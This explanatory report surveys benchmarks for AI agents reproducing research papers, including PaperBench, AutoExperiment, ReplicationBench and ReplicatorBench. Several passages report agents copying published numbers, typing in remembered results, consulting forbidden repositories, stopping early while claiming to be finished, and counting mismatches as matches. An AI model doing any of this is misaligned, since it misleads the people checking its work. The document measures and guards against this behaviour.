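A public challenge in the summer of 2026 covered far more papers, but with much less control over how people tested them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and alphaXiv, which builds tools for reading and reproducing papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from ICML, another large machine learning conference. Participants chose their own papers and agents.

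In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face instructed agents to work from the paper and any code repository or project page it had. An agent that found no usable code, data or weights still had to attempt the reproduction independently. It also had to test each of the paper's major claims, rather than a single number as in RECLAIM.

An automated judge gave a verdict on each claim. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, and a reproduction on a much smaller scale earned one. Participants could replace a paper's AI model with a similar open one and still get full marks, as long as the model wasn't the paper's contribution. This let them test papers that RECLAIM excludes because they depend on paid services.

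Abubakar Abid reported the results in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (August 2026). Over 19 days, 1,221 participants submitted 6,816 records of their attempts to reproduce 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many other attempts were inconclusive because artifacts were missing or the tests were too small.

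These percentages aren't success rates for agents, because participants could pick papers that looked easy and help their agents as much as they liked, and many papers had several attempts. Different teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers.

A more uniform test of ICML papers also found that few reproduced fully. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that SAI, a group co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, ran its own reviewing system on all 168 papers selected for talks at the conference. The system completed 105 reproductions, and more than 80% of the claims held up in only 8 of them. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, according to the article. RECLAIM's runs cost $12 on average, largely because each one has to reproduce only a single, inexpensive result.

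The challenge's organizers took particular care over claims that a paper was wrong. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, they told the automated judge not to trust the agents' assessments of their own work, and they rechecked every claimed falsification themselves. Some of the falsifications were mistaken, but others held up, including those of a flawed theorem about robustness and an evaluation distorted by filler text. When the organizers contacted authors, several confirmed the problems and began making corrections. The organizers also promised to check the prizewinners' results, but most of the successful reproductions appear to have been checked only by the automated judge.

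## AutoExperiment and PaperBench: withholding part or all of the authors' code

Kim and colleagues presented AutoExperiment at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It takes papers whose code works, deletes some of the functions and has an agent write them again. Unlike RECLAIM, it varies how much code is missing from the same set of papers. PaperBench bans the authors' code altogether.

### How AutoExperiment works

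Kim and colleagues chose four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated as part of a community challenge. They built each paper's environment by hand and confirmed that the authors' code reproduced the published results. They then picked 85 Python functions, averaging 26 lines, that implement the core of the experiments. They made each task by replacing the contents of one or more of these functions with a line that raises an error.

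Suppose the code for the bus study had a function that sorts the towns into those with free travel and those without. AutoExperiment would delete that function but keep the code that loads the data, runs the regression and prints the table. The agent would have to rewrite the function from the paper's description and the way the rest of the code uses it.

The agent gets the rest of the code, the data, a working environment and the command that runs the experiment, so it does no retrieval and almost no setup. It can run the command repeatedly to find its mistakes, within limits of 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1. It passes only if all its results are within 5% of what the original code produces. On average, it must match the results of about six experiments when one function is missing and nearly twelve when five are missing.

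Some of the original experiments take a long time, so Kim and colleagues shortened them, for instance by training a model for fewer steps. When they checked the shortened experiments against the full ones, about 96% of the attempts that passed the short version also passed the full version.

### Scores by number of missing functions

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Square of the first score |
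|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models passed almost nothing.

The last column shows how often a model would write two functions correctly if its chances on each were independent and the same as when it had to write only one. Every model did worse than that. The differences are small, and Kim and colleagues tested only 94 pairs of functions, so chance may explain much of the shortfall. Some of it may also arise because the limits on steps, time and money stay the same however much code the agent has to write, and because each deleted function removes some of the context for writing the others.

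Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often infer a single missing function from the surrounding code. With one function missing, it passed 35.3% of the tasks when it had the paper and 34.1% when it did not, a difference of one task. The paper became more important as they deleted more functions, and with four missing, GPT-4o failed every task without the paper. A test with a single missing function is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can build a method from its written description.

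Kim and colleagues also gave two models five attempts at each single-function task. GPT-4o solved 35.3% of the tasks in one attempt and 48.2% at least once in five, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31.8% to 42.2%. GPT-4o failed about half of the tasks all five times. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have failed only about 11% of them five times, so its failures came mostly from particular functions it could not write rather than from bad luck.

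The five-attempt score also depends on somebody being able to tell which attempt is right. When the models had to choose among their own attempts, they gained only part of the improvement. Someone using an agent on a new paper would have no original code to compare the attempts with.

### How much debugging helps

To measure the value of debugging, Kim and colleagues compared their agents with a fixed procedure in which the model looks up relevant passages and code, writes the missing function and runs the experiment, with no chance to correct its work. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks with the fixed procedure and 35.3% as an agent, while o3-mini passed 27.8% and 33.3%.

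The agents' first version of the code crashed 69.4% of the time. In 29.1% of runs, the agent got the code working, and in 18.6% it ended with correct code. Extra reasoning was a poor substitute for this debugging. When Kim and colleagues let o1 and o3-mini think for longer before writing their code in the fixed procedure, their scores never rose above 22.2% and 27.8%, respectively.

The gain for o3-mini is less certain than the gain for GPT-4o. Its two percentages correspond to 10 and 12 tasks out of 36, but neither corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 85. This comparison therefore probably used a smaller set, and the gain may be two tasks.

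A working environment therefore saves an agent from installing software and also lets it find errors in its own code by running it. In a broken environment, the agent would write worse code because it could not test anything.

### What four repositories can show

AutoExperiment varies the amount of missing code within each repository while keeping the paper, data, environment and command the same. Differences between papers, such as vaguer descriptions or older libraries, therefore can't explain a drop in score.

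Scores at different deletion levels are harder to compare, because a paper with many functions has far more possible combinations than a paper with few. One paper, about using explanations to guide image classifiers, supplies 33 of the 85 functions. That makes up 39% of the single-function tasks, 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible sets of five. Kim and colleagues chose the combinations at random, so unless they also balanced the papers, the scores for larger deletions depend mainly on that one paper.

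Four papers are also too few to represent machine learning, let alone other fields. Kim and colleagues chose repositories with good documentation and papers whose text closely matches the code, so the results may not apply to papers that omit steps. Even with five functions missing, the agent has the structure of the program and most of its parts. The original code is public, so a model may have seen the deleted functions in training. The scores come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and current agents would probably do much better.

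### What PaperBench supplies

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 20 papers that ICML 2024 selected for talks or special recognition. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They also excluded papers that did not describe their methods in enough detail. They then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

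Those authors helped write an addendum for each paper. The agent receives this addendum, which clarifies details that the paper leaves vague and lists the parts the agent can skip. For the bus study, an addendum might mention that the authors dropped towns with fewer than 5,000 people. RECLAIM's agents received no addendum.

The agent works in a container with internet access and one A10, a fairly modest data-center GPU. Starace and colleagues give it Hugging Face credentials and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, so that they aren't testing whether it can open online accounts. The agent still has to find and download the right data and install the software.

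The agent may search the web but may not visit sites on a blacklist, which includes the authors' own repository and any other replications. A simple program searches the logs for blacklisted addresses, and a person reviews any matches. Starace and colleagues caught agents using forbidden material in 10 of 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero.

### How PaperBench grades the work

The agent must submit its code with a script that runs all the experiments. Starace and colleagues copy the submission to a new machine and run the script there, so they can tell results the code produced from results the agent typed in by hand. They allowed up to 12 hours for each run, but the scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, so most agents had apparently not set up anything close to a full set of experiments.

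A judge then checks the submission against a rubric, a list of requirements the agent never sees, and marks each requirement as met or not met. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total.

| Type of requirement | What the judge looks for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Code that appears to implement part of the method correctly | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | Evidence that a particular experiment ran | 4,076 | 49% |
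| Result match | Results that agree with the paper's | 566 | 7% |

The shares in the table are not shares of the score. Each rubric is a tree in which a broad requirement, such as "the method works", branches into narrower ones, and the narrowest are graded pass or fail. The designers weighted each branch by its importance, and the score for a broad requirement is the weighted average of the scores below it. Every paper also counts equally in the final average, although one rubric has 1,963 pass-or-fail requirements and another has 69.

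A rubric for the bus study might give a weight of 2 to writing the regression code, 1 to running it and 1 to finding a fall of about 1.3 points. Suppose an agent writes plausible code that runs but produces an estimated fall of only 0.2 points. The agent would score 3 out of 4, or 75%, without reproducing the study's main result.

Starace and colleagues considered scoring only the results. They added the other two types so that agents could earn credit for partial progress and scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

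The judge is o3-mini, which costs about $66 per submission. On five papers that people had also graded, it had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading. It is therefore fairly reliable over hundreds of requirements but can easily be wrong about any one of them.

### The first scores, with and without running the code

Starace and colleagues gave each agent up to 12 hours per paper. Most models stopped long before that, often claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. A second scaffold prevented the agent from stopping early and instructed it to work in small steps.

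| Model | Agent could stop early | Agent could not stop early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Changing the scaffold nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's. Starace and colleagues suspect that the second scaffold's instructions suited OpenAI's models better. Changing the first scaffold only to prevent early stopping might have put Claude ahead again.

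PaperBench also has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, which grades only the code development requirements, without running the agent's code. This removes the need for a GPU and cuts the cost of grading to about $10 per paper.

With the second scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. This is the only direct comparison of the two versions that Starace and colleagues give. The full score is 19 points lower because the full benchmark also includes requirements for running experiments and matching results, on which o1 did much worse. The two scores were only weakly related (r = 0.48), so a good Code-Dev score does not reliably predict a good full score.

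Most of the tests described so far make the task easier by doing the early work for the agent. Code-Dev instead removes the last part, running the code, which also removes much of the setup because the agent doesn't need a working environment. The agent only has to write code that looks correct to a judge. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify code without running it. AutoExperiment shows how large this problem can be, since most first attempts crashed even though the agents had only one function to write.

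Code-Dev scores also depend on what other code the agent can consult. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a test on five PaperBench papers. For each paper, an automated system collected related papers, extracted code from their repositories, and rewrote and tested it. The system did not use the target paper's own repository or any other forbidden site. When o3-mini could consult this code, its average score in the PaperCoder scaffold rose from 42.3% to 53.2%, counting the best of three attempts.

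The library's benefit varied greatly between papers. It raised the score from 23% to 46% on a study of how training makes language models less toxic, but made no difference on a paper about statistical simulation. The scaffold mattered more than the library. Without the library, o3-mini scored 17.9% in the simplest scaffold and 42.3% in PaperCoder, although the simplest scaffold also had a one-hour limit.

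### The human baseline

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They planned three attempts at each of four papers and assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

After 48 hours of work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three papers, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same three. The averages leave out a fourth paper because the human attempt at it ended after 24 hours. The 48 hours include time when participants' computers ran experiments unattended.

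At first, o1 was ahead. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour but then made little further progress. The humans, who may have spent the early hours reading the paper, overtook it after about 24 hours.

The comparison favors the humans in some ways. Their score comes from the best of three people, while o1's appears to be an average of three runs. The humans could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and some had a faster GPU. The baseline shows what a well-matched expert can do with a few days of work, but three papers are too few to establish how well human experts do in general, and o1 is now an old model.

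### What the 2026 scores measure

In August 2026, Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the models of the same name, published PaperBench scores for five recent models.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |

Qwen's table labels the benchmark "PaperBench", but a note below it identifies the scores as Code-Dev scores. They can't be compared with the 21.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in 2025 or with the human baseline of 41.4%, because both come from the full benchmark. A reader who missed the note might conclude that AI agents now replicate papers more than twice as well as human experts.

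The closest earlier result is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev. Even that comparison is rough, since Qwen used a different scaffold and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the code instead of o3-mini. But the rise is so large that those changes probably don't explain all of it. The best models can now write code that satisfies a judge on most of the requirements in these papers.

Some of the improvement could come from memorization. The authors' code for nearly all of the papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that future models might have learned it in training. Banning use of the repository during the test doesn't prevent this. For models released in 2026, there were two years in which the code could have entered their training data.

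OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex report on a third version of the test, "Paperbench-10", which has ten papers. A PaperBench score therefore needs at least two labels, one for the set of papers and one for whether anyone ran the code.

### Partial credit and pass rates

PaperBench scores also can't be compared with scores from AutoExperiment, CORE-Bench or RECLAIM, even when all are percentages. Those three report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded, while PaperBench reports the average share of the weighted requirements that the agent met.

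One agent can have a higher average rubric score than another but a lower pass rate. For example, one agent might meet every requirement for two of ten papers and none for the other eight, which gives it an average rubric score and a pass rate of 20%. Another might meet 60% of the requirements for each of the ten papers, which gives it an average rubric score of 60% but a pass rate of zero.

A high average score doesn't show how often an agent meets every requirement, either. The shortest Code-Dev rubric has 36 requirements. An agent with an independent 93% chance of meeting each one would meet all 36 in only 7% of attempts. In practice, an agent's mistakes probably cluster in certain attempts, so it would meet all 36 more often than that.

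It is also unclear whether a pass should require a perfect score. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to meet every requirement, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. They also say that other rubrics would have been equally valid, and different weights would have given the same work different scores.

A pass rate can be more generous than a rubric score. RECLAIM requires only one result from each paper, so an agent could pass and still do badly on a rubric that covered all of the paper's experiments. No general formula converts one kind of score into the other, so comparing them would require grading the same submissions both ways.

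### ReplicationBench and its supplied data

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks the results of scientific code that agents write. Its main set divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by one of the paper's authors. Despite the benchmark's name, the tasks test reimplementation.

The agent receives the paper, with the answers and figures removed, and data the researchers have already downloaded. The papers' authors shared some of this data privately, so an agent working alone could not have obtained it. If an analysis depends on a compute-intensive simulation, the agent may also receive the simulation's output.

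Each task comes with detailed instructions. In an easy task, the agent counts the stars in a catalog that meet four stated conditions. In one of the hardest, it must write part of a program that simulates gravity, but the instructions list the steps of the method and many of the settings. The agent therefore has less to interpret than it would with the paper alone.

An agent completes a task only if every number it submits falls within a margin that the paper's authors set. A paper's score is the share of its tasks that the agent completes.

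According to the paper's abstract, the best models score under 20%, but in its results Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22% and GPT-5 scored 18%. Taking the best of several attempts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to 39%, so it could do many of the tasks but not reliably. Domain experts who read the logs found that agents often gave up early, skipped steps that required specialist knowledge, or wrote programs that ran out of time or memory.

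Removing the answers from the papers was important. When Ye and colleagues left them in, some agents copied the numbers, often after several failed attempts at the calculation, and scored at least 15 to 20 points higher. Models asked to guess the answers without running any code were right up to 8.3% of the time. That is large enough to matter on a benchmark where the best score was 22%, though a model that can guess a number may also be able to calculate it.

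All of these scores come from 2025 models in a simple scaffold. They probably understate current agents' abilities by a wide margin, since the best scores on CORE-Bench and PaperBench Code-Dev have risen so much.

### Twelve complete runs on four papers

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, July 2026) reports a far more favorable result. Hans and Bilionis had Codex with GPT-5.4 try to replicate four papers, three times each. All 12 runs finished, and the agent matched all 158 results it set out to reproduce. This was also reimplementation, since the agent could not use the authors' code.

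The agent received each paper's source files and any data that the paper provided or referred to. It had a powerful laptop and access to a university cluster with up to eight H100 GPUs per machine. Hans and Bilionis left the published results in the paper, but their software rejected any output that exactly copied a figure or file from it. The runs took 1.2 to 13 hours.

The workflow is designed to stop the agent from declaring success too early. The agent first lists the results it will try to reproduce. For each one, it must record the code and settings it used, the output of a successful run, and a comparison with the paper. A program checks that these records exist and are consistent, and marks the run complete only when every listed result counts as a match. If the agent stops early, it receives up to ten prompts to continue.

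The agent also sets the rule for what counts as a match for each result, such as a maximum error or a pattern that a graph must show, and is supposed to record the rule before judging its output. The program doesn't check whether the rule is strict enough. The figure of 158 out of 158 is therefore not comparable to a benchmark score, for which somebody else chooses the targets and the margin of error.

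The agent's choices varied between runs. For one paper, it listed 8 results in two runs and 25 in the third. For another paper, the three runs used the same type of rule for only 5 of 11 claims, sometimes treating a result as a number to match and sometimes as a pattern.

Hans and Bilionis therefore applied their own fixed error limits to 13 numerical results from three of the papers. Across three runs, 37 of the 39 values fell within the limits. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%, and the agent had counted both as matches. This check is better evidence than the agent's own count, and it suggests that most of the numerical matches were real.

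The sample has only four papers, and they are probably easier than average. Bilionis is an author of one. The other three introduced physics-informed neural networks, which use physical equations to train a model, and SINDy, a method for finding equations in data. Both methods are well known and have many public implementations, so GPT-5.4 could have learned to write them from other people's code without opening the authors' repositories.

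## Social-science papers reimplemented from data and a description of the methods

People who want to check a social science paper often have its data but not its code. In one study, researchers emailed authors to request the analysis code for more than 1,000 articles that used the European Social Survey, whose data any researcher can download. Only 35% of the authors supplied it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Improving reproducibility of social science research*, a press release about the study. Without the code, a checker has to recreate the analysis from the published description.

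Kohler and colleagues tested agents by giving them the data from 48 social-science papers and a summary of each paper's methods, but not the paper, its results or its code. The agents had to rebuild 222 tables with a total of 14,214 cells.

The papers come from a set of 109 that human teams had checked for the Institute for Replication. Kohler and colleagues kept the 59 whose published results the teams had reproduced perfectly with the original code, then dropped five without usable data and six without tables that their software could extract. The remaining papers appeared in economics and political science journals between 2020 and 2023. Their code averages about 5,600 lines, mostly in Stata.

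### From the paper to a blank table

In the first of four steps, a language model reads the paper and writes the summary, which describes the data and the cleaning steps. For each regression, the summary gives the outcome, sample, equation and every control variable. If the paper says only that the controls are in an appendix, the model must find and list them. It must leave out coefficients, standard errors and p-values, and must not reveal whether an effect is positive or negative. It also copies the layout of each table, putting "XXX" where the paper has a number.

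For the bus study, the summary would describe the third column as a comparison of youth unemployment in towns with and without free travel, and it would list the controls. The agent would see the row and column labels of the second table, but "XXX" would replace the figure for the 1.3-point fall.

In the second step, the agent receives the summary, the blank tables and the data in an isolated folder without web access. It writes one Python script to prepare the data and a separate script for each table, then runs them and fixes any errors. The agent may make reasonable assumptions where the summary is unclear.

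A program then compares the agent's tables with the originals, cell by cell. Finally, for each table that scored below a B, GPT-5.4 reads the authors' code and the agent's code and tries to work out why the results differ.

The agent does no retrieval and very little setup, because it writes new code and doesn't have to get the authors' old scripts running. It also skips work that human reimplementers do, such as reading the paper, following its cross-references and deciding which results to produce. It probably often skips much of the data cleaning too, since most of the replication packages the Institute for Replication examined contained data the authors had already cleaned.

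### How the grading works

Each cell gets a letter grade based on its percentage difference from the published number. The right-hand column applies the rule to the bus study's 1.3-point fall.

| Grade | Difference from the published number | Falls that would earn this grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | Under 2% | 1.3 |
| B | Under 20% | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| C | Under 40% | 0.8 to 1.0, or 1.6 to 1.8 |
| D | Under 60% | 0.6 to 0.7, or 1.9 to 2.0 |
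| E | 60% or more, or the wrong sign | 0.5 or less, 2.1 or more, or a rise |
| F | No number to compare | None |

The program first rounds the agent's number to as many digits as the paper reports, so an estimate of 1.26 would count as 1.3 and earn an A. Numbers very close to zero have their own limits, because a tiny difference can be a huge percentage of such a number.

To grade a whole table, the program gives each A five points, each B four and so on down to one point for an E, then takes the average. An average of at least 4.5 earns an A, and at least 3.5 earns a B. A table can therefore get a high grade even if its most important number is wrong. Suppose the agent gets seven of a table's eight cells exactly right, but gets an E for the eighth because it wrongly reports that free buses raised unemployment. The average is (7 × 5 + 1) / 8 = 4.5, so the table still gets an A.

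### What the agents recovered

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. The best overall was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, whose coefficients had the correct sign 91% of the time. The same model in SWE-Agent had the lowest rate, 78%. These figures are less impressive given that always guessing "positive" would be right for 68% of the published coefficients.

More than 80% of OpenCode's coefficients with GPT-5.4 were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, and so fell inside the original 95% confidence interval. This is a lenient test for a reimplementation. A standard error measures how much an estimate might vary between samples, but the agent has the original data, so the same analysis should give the same number. If the bus study's standard error were 0.5, a reimplementation that estimated a fall of only 0.4 points would be inside the interval but get an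 E under the grading rule.

The agents scored lower on stricter measures. The best agents matched just over 40% of coefficients exactly or almost exactly. The best agents earned an A on more than a fifth of the tables and an A or B on more than 60%. Grades for whole papers were slightly lower. The agents did better on tables of descriptive statistics, such as averages, than on tables of results.

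OpenCode with GPT-5.4 also made more than twice as many tool calls as the other combinations, took longer and cost more. Across all the agents, doubling the amount of text generated on a paper was associated with a grade 0.17 points higher on the five-point scale. When Kohler and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the difference shrank to 0.10 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. They did not experimentally vary how much work the agents did, so they can't say how much of OpenCode's lead came from doing more.

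### Missing cells

All these accuracy figures leave out cells that the agent did not fill in, and there were many of them.

| Agent | Cells filled in | Coefficients filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 72% | 85% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 68% | 85% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 84% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 64% | 81% |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-5.4 | 57% | 80% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 54% | 84% |
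| SWE-Agent, GLM-5 | 52% | 76% |

If missing coefficients count as failures, OpenCode's score falls from 91% to about 74% (0.91 × 0.81). SWE-Agent's score with GPT-5.4 falls from 78% to about 62%, which is worse than always guessing "positive". The share of OpenCode's coefficients inside the original confidence interval falls from just over 80% to about 65%.

The grading program ignores blank cells when it averages a table, so an agent that fills in half of a table correctly and leaves the rest blank still gets an A. When Kohler and colleagues counted the blank cells, grades fell and a different agent had the highest paper-level grade.

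Agents could not have filled in every cell, because some papers in the sample have only part of their data available. The fairest figure is therefore somewhere between the results of the two ways of counting.

### When the paper leaves something out

GPT-5.4 looks for the cause of a wrong result by following the analysis through the authors' code, the paper, the summary and the agent's code, in that order. The cause is the point where information from one document was lost or changed in the next. For example, if the paper describes a step correctly but the summary omits it, GPT-5.4 attributes the error to the model that wrote the summary.

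One paper in the *Economic Journal* uses data that codes each politician's party as a number. The original code treats 200 as the Democrats. The paper omits this, so the summary does too, and each agent had to guess. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant the Democrats and got a C on the table. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly chose 200 and got a B. GPT-5.4 attributed Claude Code's error to the paper, because the text left out information that was in the original code.

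In another paper, the missing detail was the type of F-statistic, which was used to judge the strength of a statistical method. The paper used a version that a Stata command calculates automatically. Claude Code reported the default version from a Python library and got a D, while OpenCode worked out the right formula and got a B.

Problems in the original papers were the most common cause of errors across all the agents, ahead of the agents' own mistakes. Other errors came from missing data and faulty summaries. Kohler and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions of methods may now limit automated reproduction as much as the models' ability does.

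The classification doesn't support strong conclusions, however. Under its rules, a bad guess about something the summary left out never counts as the agent's error, even if a careful agent could have found the answer. For example, an agent unsure about the party codes might have counted the politicians under each code and compared the totals with the known size of each party. The better agents had fewer errors attributed to the papers, which suggests that agents could fill some of the gaps.

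GPT-5.4 also seems to have applied the rules inconsistently. One table required a specialized method for measuring indirect effects, and all seven agents used a simpler calculation instead. GPT-5.4 attributed Claude Code's substitution to the agent ignoring the summary, but attributed similar substitutions by the other six to the paper.

Kohler and colleagues checked 53 of the differences by hand, all from four short papers. They agreed that 49 were real. Of those, they confirmed the stated cause for only 33, judged it wrong for six and were unsure about ten. When two people independently assessed the same 27 cases, they gave the same answer about the cause in only 13. On a subset of papers, using Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-5.4 to assign causes raised the share of differences blamed on agents from 33% to 45%. Incomplete papers clearly cause some failures, but the data don't establish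 that they cause more than the agents do.

### The same study with more and less information

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its experiment varied what agents knew about a single study, Brady and Finnigan's 2014 test of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents had to reproduce 72 coefficients from two of the study's tables. With Brady and Finnigan's code, Claude Code and Codex matched all 72.

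Given a description of the statistical model but not the code, both agents got the sign and significance right for more than 91% of the coefficients. Claude Code exactly matched the published odds ratio, the paper's measure of effect size, in 17% of cases, and Codex did so in 58%. Each agent had only about a 1% chance of matching the odds ratio, test statistic and significance marker together.

The paper and its supplement omit several choices that affect who is in the sample, including how the authors handled the income code 999,996, which marks people who gave no answer. Different reasonable choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. Some of the smaller mismatches may instead arise because Stata and Python can round or calculate a statistic differently. Kohler and colleagues' agents faced the same difficulty, since most of the original code was in Stata.

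Human programmers have trouble with incomplete descriptions too. *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* (2021) recounts how Chanda and Miller tried to rebuild a well-known 1991 computer model from its published description and could not reproduce its graphs. When they got the original code, they found three features that the text had omitted or described differently. Removing those features made the model's main findings stronger. A failed reimplementation can therefore reveal something useful about a study, but under Kohler and colleagues' grading, the new numbers would just count as wrong.

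### Repeated runs and memorization

An agent's results can also vary between runs on the same paper. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex CLI, the latter with GPT-5.4, attempt 20 randomly chosen papers three times each. For more than 80% of the tables, the best and worst grades were no more than one letter apart. Individual coefficients were much less stable, and about half differed by a statistically significant amount between runs. This variation may not show in a table's grade, which averages many cells and, in this comparison, leaves out missing ones. Small differences between agents in the main results may therefore be due to chance.

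Kohler and colleagues also ran a smaller test for memorization, comparing the agents' performance on five *Economic Journal* papers from before the models' training cutoffs and five from after. The agents did slightly better on the newer papers, though the difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that they were recalling results. But a test of ten papers could easily miss a moderate effect, and nobody had checked that these ten were reproducible.

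All 48 papers in the main test are old enough for the models to have seen them in training. Kohler and colleagues argue that a remembered result would be hard to exploit, because the agent has to write code that calculates it from the data. An agent could still remember how the original authors coded a variable, or type a remembered number directly into its script. A language model searched the scripts for typed-in results and flagged 42 of 335 runs. The flagged runs had an average grade of 2.55 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for the others, so typing in numbers probably did not inflate the overall scores.

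### Why the agents could not read the paper

Kohler and colleagues hid the paper because agents in earlier versions of the system often copied the published numbers instead of calculating them. Alizadeh and colleagues saw similar copying on SocSci-Repro-Bench when they supplied the PDF. In Kohler and colleagues' final setup, the paper and the original code were still on the same machine but outside the agent's folder. The researchers searched the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, inspected the most serious suspected violations, and repeated any run in which an agent broke the rules.

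Hiding the paper makes a correct number much better evidence that the agent calculated it. But reading a paper is part of a replicator's work, and it can be difficult. The bus study might mention only in a footnote that its sample excludes towns with fewer than 5,000 people. A human replicator has to find the footnote and realize that it affects the second table. Here, another model does this and puts the rule in the summary. If that model misses the footnote, the agent gets a lower grade for an omission it could not have noticed.

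Kohler and colleagues tested how much the form of the summary matters. For ten papers, they replaced the detailed specifications with a prose description like a good methods section. The accuracy of individual coefficients hardly changed, and grades for whole papers fell by about a third of a letter, which is within the normal variation between runs. The agents apparently didn't need every regression spelled out. But in both versions another model had read the paper for them, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they would have done with the paper alone.

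Hiding the results also stops agents from checking their work against them. Someone who has the paper on the bus study and gets a fall of 0.4 points can see that it reports 1.3 and look for the mistake. Miske and colleagues' analysts had the papers when they wrote new code for SCORE, so their 43% rate of precise reproduction is not a fair baseline for agents that never saw the published numbers.

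In the immigration study, adding the published results to the description of the methods raised Codex's rate of matching all three statistics from about 1% to 39%. Claude Code's rate stayed below 1%. Codex's gain came from a few very successful runs, in which Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues think it may have worked out how the original Stata program calculated and rounded its numbers. Copying from the published table could also produce a high score, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

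## ReplicatorBench: finding new data before testing a claim

The benchmarks in the earlier sections test whether an agent can reproduce a study's results. ReplicatorBench tests replication in the strict sense, because the agent has to search the web for new data and decide whether a published claim holds up on them.

Nguyen and colleagues released a first version in February 2026 with 19 studies. The June version has 39 studies and 3,128 graded items. All come from SCORE, so each study has a human team's plan, data and final report to compare with the agent's work. The search test covers only the 19 studies whose new data are on the web.

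Nguyen and colleagues chose claims that a single statistical test can settle, and replications whose plan, data access and code were well documented. Many SCORE replications lacked good documentation for at least one of these. Human teams had already found suitable data for all 19 studies in the search test, so no agent had to search for data that didn't exist.

### The three stages

ReplicatorBench divides a replication into extraction, generation and interpretation, and grades each stage separately.

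| Stage | What the agent does | What its work is compared with | Items per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: reading | Records the original paper's claim, data, methods and results | Notes by trained annotators | 24 |
| Extraction: search | Lists web addresses for new data | Addresses in the human team's plan | Varies |
| Generation: design | Writes a plan for the replication | The human team's preregistered plan | 30 |
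| Generation: execution | Builds the environment, runs the code and fixes errors | A checklist | 10 |
| Interpretation | Compares the new result with the original | The human team's final report | 13 |
| Verdict | Decides whether the claim passed | The human team's verdict | 1 |

The verdict follows SCORE's main criterion, so for the bus study the agent would have to decide whether unemployment fell significantly more in the towns with free buses.

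GPT-4o grades everything except the search and the verdict, which need no judge. The design and interpretation scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-5 instead, the design score of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 98 to 54 out of 100, and GPT-5's own interpretation score fell from 93 to 77. GPT-5's execution score hardly changed, at 96 with one judge and 94 with the other. On a sample of 128 items, GPT-4o's grades correlated more strongly with human graders' (0.66) than GPT-5's did (0.53).

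### The agent gets the data whatever it finds

After the search, the agent receives a folder of data that Nguyen and colleagues prepared from the human team's replication, even if the agent found nothing or found the wrong data. For example, an agent working on the bus study might return a link to national unemployment figures with no breakdown by town, but it would still have the right figures for the right towns in the next stage.

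Search errors therefore never affect the verdict, and no ReplicatorBench score measures how often an agent could start with a claim, find its own data and reach the right verdict.

The later stages have two conditions. In the easy one, the agent receives the data and code. In the hard one, it receives only the data and has to write the analysis from the paper's description.

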